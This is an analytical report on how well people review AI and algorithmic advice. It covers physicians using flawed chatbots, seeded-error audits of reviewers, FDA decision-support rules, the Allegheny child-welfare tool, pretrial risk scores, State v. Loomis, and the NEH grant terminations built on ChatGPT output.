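The second row assumes that the signal had no effect when the advice was right. If the signal made physicians doubt correct advice, and so lowered their scores on those cases by 0.8 points, it would have no net benefit at the 5% error rate. However, physicians who seldom see an error may be less watchful than those in the trials, which would make each error more harmful.

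### Help that works mainly when the AI is right

Experiments outside medicine show more clearly how the form of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The AI fact-checker that assisted them was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while people working alone were right on 75.1%. But on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence in its verdict, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

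The researchers concentrated on these harder sentences and varied what the AI showed. People who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were about 86% accurate when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people on the same sentences. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Only one of the nine forms of help raised accuracy overall. It showed people the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not change significantly when it was wrong (64.0% with help, 61.5% without). In a later round, after people had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

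*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a wider range of questions. People saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's preferred answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

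Neither experiment used professionals, and Xu and colleagues caution that experts might do better on questions that need specialist knowledge. But wrong advice also misled the physicians in Pakistan, who were experts.

### What changes as models improve

A better model makes fewer errors, which is good for patients but leaves the reviewer with less to contribute. This can happen quickly. In Xu and colleagues' data, the model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of people answered 49.9% correctly. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so they were wrong where the model was right on about 28%. If people had replaced the model's answer with their own whenever the two differed, they would have introduced about three errors for every one they corrected.

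Physicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported that physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so physicians with access to it gained very little of its advantage. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. The same article reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

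The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot. Xi (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, summarises a test in which 21 models, given 29 standard cases, were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but poor at producing a differential diagnosis. A disease missing from that list can lead to an error of omission, which is harder to notice than a false statement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify.

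Suppose a chatbot errs in 1% of cases and a physician catches half the errors. By the formula in the first section, the physician improves the results only if he or she changes fewer than about one in 200 correct answers to wrong ones. A physician who has examined the patient and has information the chatbot lacks may manage this, but it is hard for one who only rereads the same notes.

### Auditing reviewers with seeded errors

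A hospital can find out how well its own physicians review by turning the trial design into a routine audit. *Seeded errors* are known mistakes that an auditor places among a tool's outputs. The audit could run as follows:

1. Collect past cases in which later tests confirmed the diagnosis, and have the current chatbot write advice on each. Specialists correct any mistakes.
2. Ask the specialists to make a second version of each piece of advice with one error in it, following the trial's rule that the error must matter clinically and that a trained doctor could identify it. Some errors should be omissions, such as a dangerous condition deleted from the list.
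3. Decide at random which physician sees which version. In the 2025 trial, as its advance registration in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* specifies, both groups worked on the same six cases, so a difference in scores could not come from one group having harder cases.
4. Mix the cases into ordinary work at a low rate. Staff should know that audits happen but not which cases belong to them, and the hospital must make sure that no planted error can reach a living patient's treatment.
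5. Have assessors who do not know which version a physician saw score the final decisions.

Reviewers who catch every seeded error in a test may still have a miss rate well above zero. If they miss a share *m* of errors, the probability that they catch all *n* seeded errors is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this probability falls to 5%, and it is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. If reviewers miss none of 60 seeded errors, the bound is about 5%, so they could still be missing up to one error in 20. A single miss raises the bound to nearly 8%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 seeded errors without a miss.

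The calculation treats every seeded error as an independent test. If 20 physicians receive three errors each, a perfect score is some evidence about the group's miss rate but almost none about any one physician's. A physician who catches all three could still have a miss rate as high as 63%. The bound also applies only to the kind of error in the audit, and a chatbot's own mistakes may be subtler than those the specialists thought of.

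The audit also needs to include correct advice, because reviewers can make it wrong. If a chatbot errs in 2% of cases and physicians catch 95% of the errors, review does more good than harm only if physicians make fewer than about 1.9% of the correct answers wrong. If they leave 60 out of 60 correct answers intact, the rule of three shows only that the rate at which they introduce errors is probably below 5%. A hospital would need at least 155 correct answers, all left intact, to show that review helps.

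Counting overrides takes much less work than an audit, since the software can log them automatically, but the count cannot replace the audit. The table shows two imaginary clinics that use the same chatbot, which is wrong in 5% of cases.

| Per 1,000 cases | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 60 | 60 |
| Errors corrected, out of 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Correct answers spoiled, out of 950 | 15 | 50 |
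| Errors after review | 20 | 90 |

Both clinics have an override rate of 6%. Clinic A's physicians remove more than half the errors, and Clinic B's nearly double them.

Agreement is just as ambiguous, because a person who agrees with an AI may have reached the same conclusion independently (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). Raees and Papangelis therefore excluded from their review studies that measured only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. When a chatbot is optional, the log may not even show which physicians reviewed its advice, because a physician can agree with the advice without ever opening it.

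### The FDA's rule on independent review

American regulation gives weight to a clinician's ability to check software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps diagnose disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance.

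Software falls outside device regulation under this exemption only if it meets all four of the criteria in the statute:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

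The first criterion keeps mammography software under regulation, but software that suggests diagnoses from written information can qualify for the exemption. A transcript of the guidance, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), includes an example close to the trials in Pakistan: software that gives a clinician a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Software that offers only one diagnosis does not strictly meet the third criterion. However, if only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

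For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning, and the FDA also cites automation bias as a reason. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version placed this limit under the third criterion, and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

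The rule thus assumes that a clinician with enough time and the right information will exercise independent judgment. The 2025 trial casts doubt on the assumption about time. Its physicians had over 12 minutes a case, no emergency, other references and training in how to question a chatbot, yet chatbot errors that a trained doctor could identify still lowered their scores substantially. The trial is not an exact test of the exemption, because it did not use a product with the documentation that the FDA recommends.

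The evidence is mixed on whether more information helps clinicians reject bad advice. The 2026 trial offers some support for the FDA's approach, since part of its signal was a benchmark result, much like the test results the FDA wants developers to disclose. But the rest was a rating by three outside models, which the guidance does not ask for and which may have produced the whole improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which a systematically biased AI model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. That tool read images, so it would not qualify for the exemption, but the finding is still relevant to whether explanations help.

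In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning, and did best when they saw only the evidence. Software under the exemption shows a recommendation with its basis, which is closer to the version that misled people. The participants were not clinicians, so a medical version of the experiment would be worth running before the FDA relies further on this safeguard.

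The FDA has begun to consider chatbots separately. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA's discussion paper proposes no policy change but suggests judging risk partly by how independently the software acts. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

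The exemption settles only whether the FDA regulates the software as a device, so a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can still sue the physician for malpractice. Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to bear more of the responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these groups are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them.

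One part of that evaluation would fit into the existing guidance. The FDA notes that developers may in some cases need usability testing to check whether their software meets the fourth criterion. A test with deliberately inserted errors would measure whether clinicians reject bad recommendations, whereas a review of the labelling can show only that they had the information to do so.

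## Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County: workers who overrode wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong risk scores at the child-protection agency, an error that would have endangered children if planted as a test. Three researchers later worked out how the staff had responded. The staff did better than the physicians who used the flawed chatbot.

### What the tool predicts and who decides

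People who suspect child abuse or neglect can call the county's hotline. A call worker decides whether to *screen in* the call, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or to screen it out. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, including sexual abuse and bodily injury. The county can choose whether to investigate reports of other risks to a child (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

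Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given workers a risk score to help with these discretionary decisions. Callers' reports are often vague, while the county's databases hold hundreds of data elements about the people involved, which are hard to use systematically. The first version of the tool, described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), used demographics, earlier child-welfare cases, welfare benefits, criminal and juvenile justice records, and behavioural health data for everyone connected with the call. For each child, one statistical model estimated the probability of removal from the home, and another the probability of a further call to the hotline. The software converted these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child on either model.

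The worker saw this number without any explanation. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still dismiss the call with a supervisor's approval. The worker also had the caller's account and could look up the family's records directly.

The county introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018. According to its 2024 description, the tool now estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years because of serious safety problems. Officials decide whether to remove a child, so the score partly reflects how they have treated similar families in the past.

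### What workers did with the wrong scores

The fault was in the database queries that fed the tool. Some returned zeros where a family had a history, so the tool calculated the score from incomplete information. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most were the same or nearly the same, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. The recalculated scores are also imperfect, because some details, such as who the suspected perpetrator is, change as a case develops.

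The analysis covered 11,802 calls on which workers had discretion.

| What the worker saw | Share of calls screened in |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all calls | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, lower than it should have been | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | Around 30% |

Workers followed the mandatory label less often when it was wrong, but still more than half the time. They dismissed 43% of the calls that carried it by mistake and slightly under 34% of those that carried it correctly. These shares are not the *d* and *f* of the review formula, because a correctly calculated score does not determine what the worker should do. A worker may have good reason to dismiss a high-scoring call, for example if a colleague has just investigated the family.

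The evidence that workers overrode wrong scores is stronger for scores that were too low. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The British mammogram readers, by contrast, missed more cancers when the software had missed them.

The investigations suggest that the workers were right to be concerned. Among screened-in calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case and provided services for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the calls that workers dismissed.

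The workers had not simply ignored the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different calls. They screened in 71% of the calls that met the threshold for the mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool. The score may not explain the whole increase, since workers screened in these calls at a similar rate even when the score they saw was far too low.

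### Why the workers could correct the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers' other sources of information were a key reason they overrode wrong scores. A caller may describe something that no database contains. Workers could also open records that still held the correct history when the tool received zeros. They therefore had the independent information that effective review requires, and they had learned to interpret it before the tool existed.

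The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. A worker who hears an alarming account and reads a long case history will probably send an investigator whatever the score. This protects children from a faulty score, but it would not work as well if the records were wrong, because the same mistake would affect both the worker's judgment and the score.

The study examined past decisions, so it could not test which features of the workplace mattered. For instance, the tool did not explain its scores. Seeing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well, since they would never have screened calls without a score. That question is more pressing now that the tool is ten years old.

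### Whether overrides narrow racial gaps

Investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, so it matters whether Black families face more of them without good reason. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. The screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, but the researchers concluded that the tool had not significantly changed the disparity.

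*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the study as finding that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones. This is compatible with the earlier result, because workers can keep a tool from widening a gap without making the gap smaller than it was before.

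A score can also help workers correct their own judgments. *Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. A low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. These workers were keen to treat families more equally, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

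There are several reasons not to take comfort from the Allegheny overrides. The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the racial disparity that workers are credited with reducing is hypothetical. A smaller disparity also does not prove that decisions are better, because workers could produce one by missing Black children in danger or needlessly investigating more white families. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also raises the concern that families in the system are already over-surveilled and that this bias becomes part of the tool.

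The American Civil Liberties Union published its own analysis in 2023. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, the analysis found that the tool led to investigations of a larger share of Black families, and that households scored higher if someone living there had a disability. These findings come from an advocacy group, not a court.

The county points to an independent ethical review, which found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. But accuracy is hard to define. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody called about the child again within two months. Both measures depend on how callers and officials behave, so if they watch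 Black families more closely, a biased decision can count as accurate.

The tool was still in use in October 2026. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the tool as a support for professional judgment. Staff can respond to a call by opening a formal investigation, offering services or choosing a less intrusive form of help.

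### Judges who see a risk score before trial

American judges make a similar decision soon after an arrest, when they release the person without payment or require cash bail. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses the person's age and eight facts about criminal history. It rates the risks of missing a court date and of a new offence from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rule for turning these ratings into a recommendation.

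A team including the statistician Kosuke Imai tested the PSA in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge received the assessment in each case. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the decisions had become more accurate. The table gives their counts for 1,891 first arrests, with percentages calculated from those counts.

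| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Judge required cash bail, PSA recommended release | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have missed court or offended, or released someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. But because cases were randomised, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released. If fewer released people offend in one group, the judge must have required cash bail from more of the would-be offenders in that group. The same reasoning applies to people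 who would not offend. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing either group's actual rate.

They found no significant difference. The PSA moved the judge's decisions towards its recommendations without making them more accurate. Following every recommendation would have been worse, because the PSA recommended cash bail for more people who did not need it, so the judge's review prevented some of the tool's errors. These results come from interim data in one county.

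In a larger trial in four Utah counties, by contrast, judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. The judges required cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the PSA and 46.1% when they did.

Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm one attributes to cash bail and to new offences. The more harmful cash bail is, the stronger the case for giving judges the PSA. A risk score also predicts only what people will do if released, not whether bail would change it. Bail may prevent some people from offending, make no difference to others, and lead still others to offend. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that accounts for these possibilities, but they have not yet built one for courts to use.

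Automation bias does not seem to be the main problem among judges. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and found that judges often overrode the tools, that the tools had at most modest effects on decisions, and that there was no evidence of over-reliance. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time.

But frequent overrides are not necessarily good ones, because extra information helps only reviewers who can tell which parts of it matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of future misconduct.

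### State v. Loomis: a score with written warnings

The leading case on risk scores at sentencing concerned how much weight a judge may give them. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. His sentences totaled 11 years, six of them in confinement.

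Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. Northpointe kept its method secret, so Loomis could not check the score's accuracy. The score also used gender and data about groups instead of the individual.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments and upheld the sentence. The court noted that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about criminal history in the COMPAS report. It also held that using gender made the tool more accurate, and that judges could consider group data alongside other factors.

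But the court limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the determinative factor in deciding whether the community can safely supervise the offender. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

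- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

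The sentencing judge knew about the limits on using the scores, but not about these cautions. The Supreme Court still found no violation, because it concluded that the judge had given COMPAS little or no weight. It relied partly on the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score. That statement is weak evidence of independent review, because people cannot easily tell how much a number influenced them, and a judge defending a sentence has a reason to say that it made no difference.

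The limits are also hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is difficult to separate from deciding whether to imprison them. Any factor that changes the result in a close case could be called determinative, but a score that never changes a result is useless. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes law professor Christopher Slobogin, who doubts that this can work in practice. He says a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

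### Does a warning make review effective?

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's solution, a warning about the machine's limitations, on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants assessed 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the same title, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, and did not help them identify who would reoffend. Using plainer language and adding information about the low accuracy of machine predictions made essentially no difference.

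The participants were not judges, and they decided on bail instead of sentences. Judges may take a Supreme Court's warning more seriously. But the same warning accompanies every COMPAS score, right or wrong, so it can make a judge more sceptical of all the scores without helping the judge pick out the wrong ones. The Allegheny workers had no warning about the fault in their tool, but they had the caller's account and the correct records, which differed from case to case.

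The list of questions and answers in the COMPAS report is more useful in this respect. A defendant who sees a wrong number of arrests can point it out, and the judge can then discount the score. But the list would not reveal a mistake in the secret weights.

Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote a concurring opinion, would have required judges to go beyond reading the cautions and explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. A higher court could then check the reasoning, although a judge can still write a careful explanation for a decision that the score has already influenced. Judges would also need to understand the tool, but when the Supreme Court justices repeatedly asked both sides at the hearing how COMPAS worked, they received few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused.

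## The cancelled humanities grants: ChatGPT's answers adopted without review

The two officials who chose which American humanities grants to cancel in April 2025 had only short descriptions in a spreadsheet and, for many grants, a one-line answer from ChatGPT, whereas the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had a case file as well as a COMPAS score. The government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grant holders sued and won on 7 May 2026 in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* reconstructs how the officials chose the grants, using emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

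### How the agency normally decides

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. Expert panels, NEH staff and an advisory council assess an application before the chair decides on it. Chairs accept the council's recommendation more than 90% of the time.

The NEH very rarely terminates a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with roughly two decades at the agency, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and in the examples he remembered, the recipients had broken the terms of the grant.

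### From spreadsheet to termination letter

In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded under President Biden high, medium, low or not applicable, according to how much it involved DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology".

On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up by executive order. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities scholarship. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "immigrants", "tribal" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

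The two men used the staff's spreadsheet as a starting point. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each project's description, the size of the grant and whether any money was unspent. They did not read the applications or the NEH's earlier assessments of them.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and then explaining. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

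This wording made false positives likely. Much work on history or culture relates in some way to diversity or inclusion, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a passing connection from a project's main purpose. An answer of 120 characters also leaves little room for an argument. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might also have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to label grants as DEI, but nobody appears to have tested this.

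Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into new spreadsheets, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff's ratings. These spreadsheets became the basis for the final lists of about 1,477 grants to cancel and the grants to keep. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 carried the DEI label. DOGE cancelled the other 400 or so without it, because Fox and Cavanaugh were also targeting grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. A grant could therefore be cancelled even if ChatGPT had answered "No".

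Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE sent termination letters from an email address outside the NEH. The standard letter cited the President's agenda and gave no reason specific to the project, so recipients could not point out a mistaken rationale.

ChatGPT's role became known only through the lawsuit. The government at first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ordered a fuller search, which found about 3,700 more.

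### Errors that anyone could have spotted

One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT answered "Yes" on the grounds that the industry had influenced officials and affected waste management. The answer ended with the tag "#DEI", without any stated link to diversity, equity or inclusion. Another grant would have paid to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts broadcast between 1958 and 1979. ChatGPT's explanation was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI.

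ChatGPT was also inconsistent. It answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because the project would recognise their contributions, but "No" for a project in which veterans, serving soldiers and people from West Texas would discuss war literature, because it "focuses on veterans".

Unlike the output of the tumour-finding software that Htin describes, these answers were easy to check, because a reviewer needed no expertise or further documents. Anyone who read the plastics description next to ChatGPT's explanation could see that the explanation did not support the label.

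McMahon did not count how many of the 1,057 labels were wrong. She said many had no discernible connection to DEI, but accepted that others identified themes people commonly associate with it.

### A reviewer who does not look and a reviewer who has no power

Fox and Cavanaugh could have kept any grant on the list, but McMahon found no evidence that either man had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense. Although Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that a human judgment followed, neither he nor the government could identify a case in which he had disagreed with a rationale and spared the grant.

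A lack of overrides proves little on its own, but this tool made obvious mistakes, and a careful reviewer would have rejected at least some of its answers.

Carelessness also does not explain every cancellation. In sworn testimony given before the judgment, Fox defended several of ChatGPT's answers. He agreed that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices, so a closer reading would not have saved that grant. As in the hiring and lending experiments that the EDPS described, the result depended partly on what the reviewers were trying to achieve.

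Nobody told Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair at the time, that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he could see that some of them were inadequate. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that funding should continue wherever the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, but he acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation.

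McDonald was also under pressure to cooperate. The day before, Fox had written to him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on its side. DOGE staff then wrote the letters and typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had not applied this pressure and that Fox's message was a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald was a flawed reviewer. He allowed DOGE to use his name, and he described the aim as a "clean slate". He raised most of his objections to particular rationales only later, when lawyers showed him individual entries during his testimony. He also testified that he had been the final decider. McMahon rejected this because McDonald's own email contradicted it and he could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, asking for his view was not a real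 query, since his answer could not change the output.

The two failures had the same effect under the review formula, in which the share of errors a reviewer corrects, *d*, equals the share the reviewer notices multiplied by the share of those the reviewer then corrects. If Fox noticed none of the errors, *d* was zero even though he had the authority to correct them. If McDonald had noticed 60% of them, *d* would still have been zero, because DOGE ignored his objections.

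The remedies differ, though. Fox might have caught more errors if someone had required him to read the applications and record his reasons. McDonald needed the authority to take a grant off the list. An audit with seeded errors could miss McDonald's problem if it recorded only whether the reviewer objected. It would also have to check whether the objection changed the final decision.

### What the court held

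McMahon granted summary judgment, ruling without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts. She held the terminations unlawful on three grounds.

DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, because Congress gave power over NEH funding to the agency's chair. The government argued that DOGE had only advised McDonald, who made the decision. McMahon found that DOGE had controlled the lists, overruled McDonald and sent the letters, and she called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". The government had also told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was purely advisory, which made it harder to defend what DOGE had done at the NEH.

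McDonald's lack of power was therefore important evidence of who made the decision. In July 2025, before the government disclosed the DOGE documents, McMahon had found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on this point.

The terminations also violated the First Amendment. McMahon held that NEH grants support the recipients' own speech, and that the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes a viewpoint. The government may still choose its own message, and Congress may decline to fund an activity. But no statute barred the NEH from funding DEI projects, and Congress had told the agency to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture. Targeting grants because of their association with the Biden administration also violated the First Amendment.

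Finally, the terminations denied *equal protection*, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination by the government. Fox's search terms included words for racial and ethnic groups, immigrants and gay people. In hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's only rationale was a project's connection with a particular race, sex or other protected trait. McMahon cited the two veterans' projects as an example of a distinction based on race. Fox admitted he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race when it applied the idea of DEI.

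The government said it wanted to reward merit and reduce waste. McMahon rejected this explanation because a project's connection with a race or sex measures neither merit nor waste, and because nobody had compared the merits of the grants before cancelling them.

### Why "the AI did it" failed as a defence

According to McMahon, the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. In the passage she quotes from its brief, the government makes a milder argument, that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out context and inform the rationales. Neither argument would have helped the government much, because Fox either made the classifications himself or adopted ChatGPT's.

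McMahon answered that DOGE officials had selected ChatGPT, written the prompt, decided what it should look for and used its answers to justify the cancellations. ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", so the Constitution did not treat the two as separate actors. She compared the defence to the excuse that lawyers could offer when courts sanction them for citations invented by AI. Later in the opinion she wrote more generally that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of an official action, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

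On this reasoning, the government was responsible because it used ChatGPT's answers, whether or not anyone had checked them. If Fox had carefully considered every rationale before approving it, the classifications would have been even more clearly his. Without that review, however, the government could not argue that an official had judged each grant independently and would have cancelled it anyway.

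Judge McMahon also looked beyond McDonald, whose name was on the letters, and examined who had drawn up the lists and who had been able to change them. Otherwise, McDonald could easily have taken the blame for a process he did not control, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The principle covers a government deployer that has violated the Constitution. OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT, was not a defendant, so the court did not address whether a supplier can be liable. In a negligence claim against a private company, the principle would help show that the company was responsible for its tool's output, but the claimant would still have to prove that the company had been careless and had caused harm.

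### What better review could not have fixed

McMahon did not hold that a person must review AI output before a government agency acts on it. The plaintiffs came closest to raising this question in their claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, which prohibits arbitrary and capricious decisions by federal agencies. They argued that the government had broken this law by terminating grants en masse without considering each one.

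McMahon left that claim undecided. Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether a district court could hear it, and winning it would not have given the plaintiffs any additional relief. It remains an open question whether an agency acts unlawfully simply by copying ChatGPT's answers without checking them.

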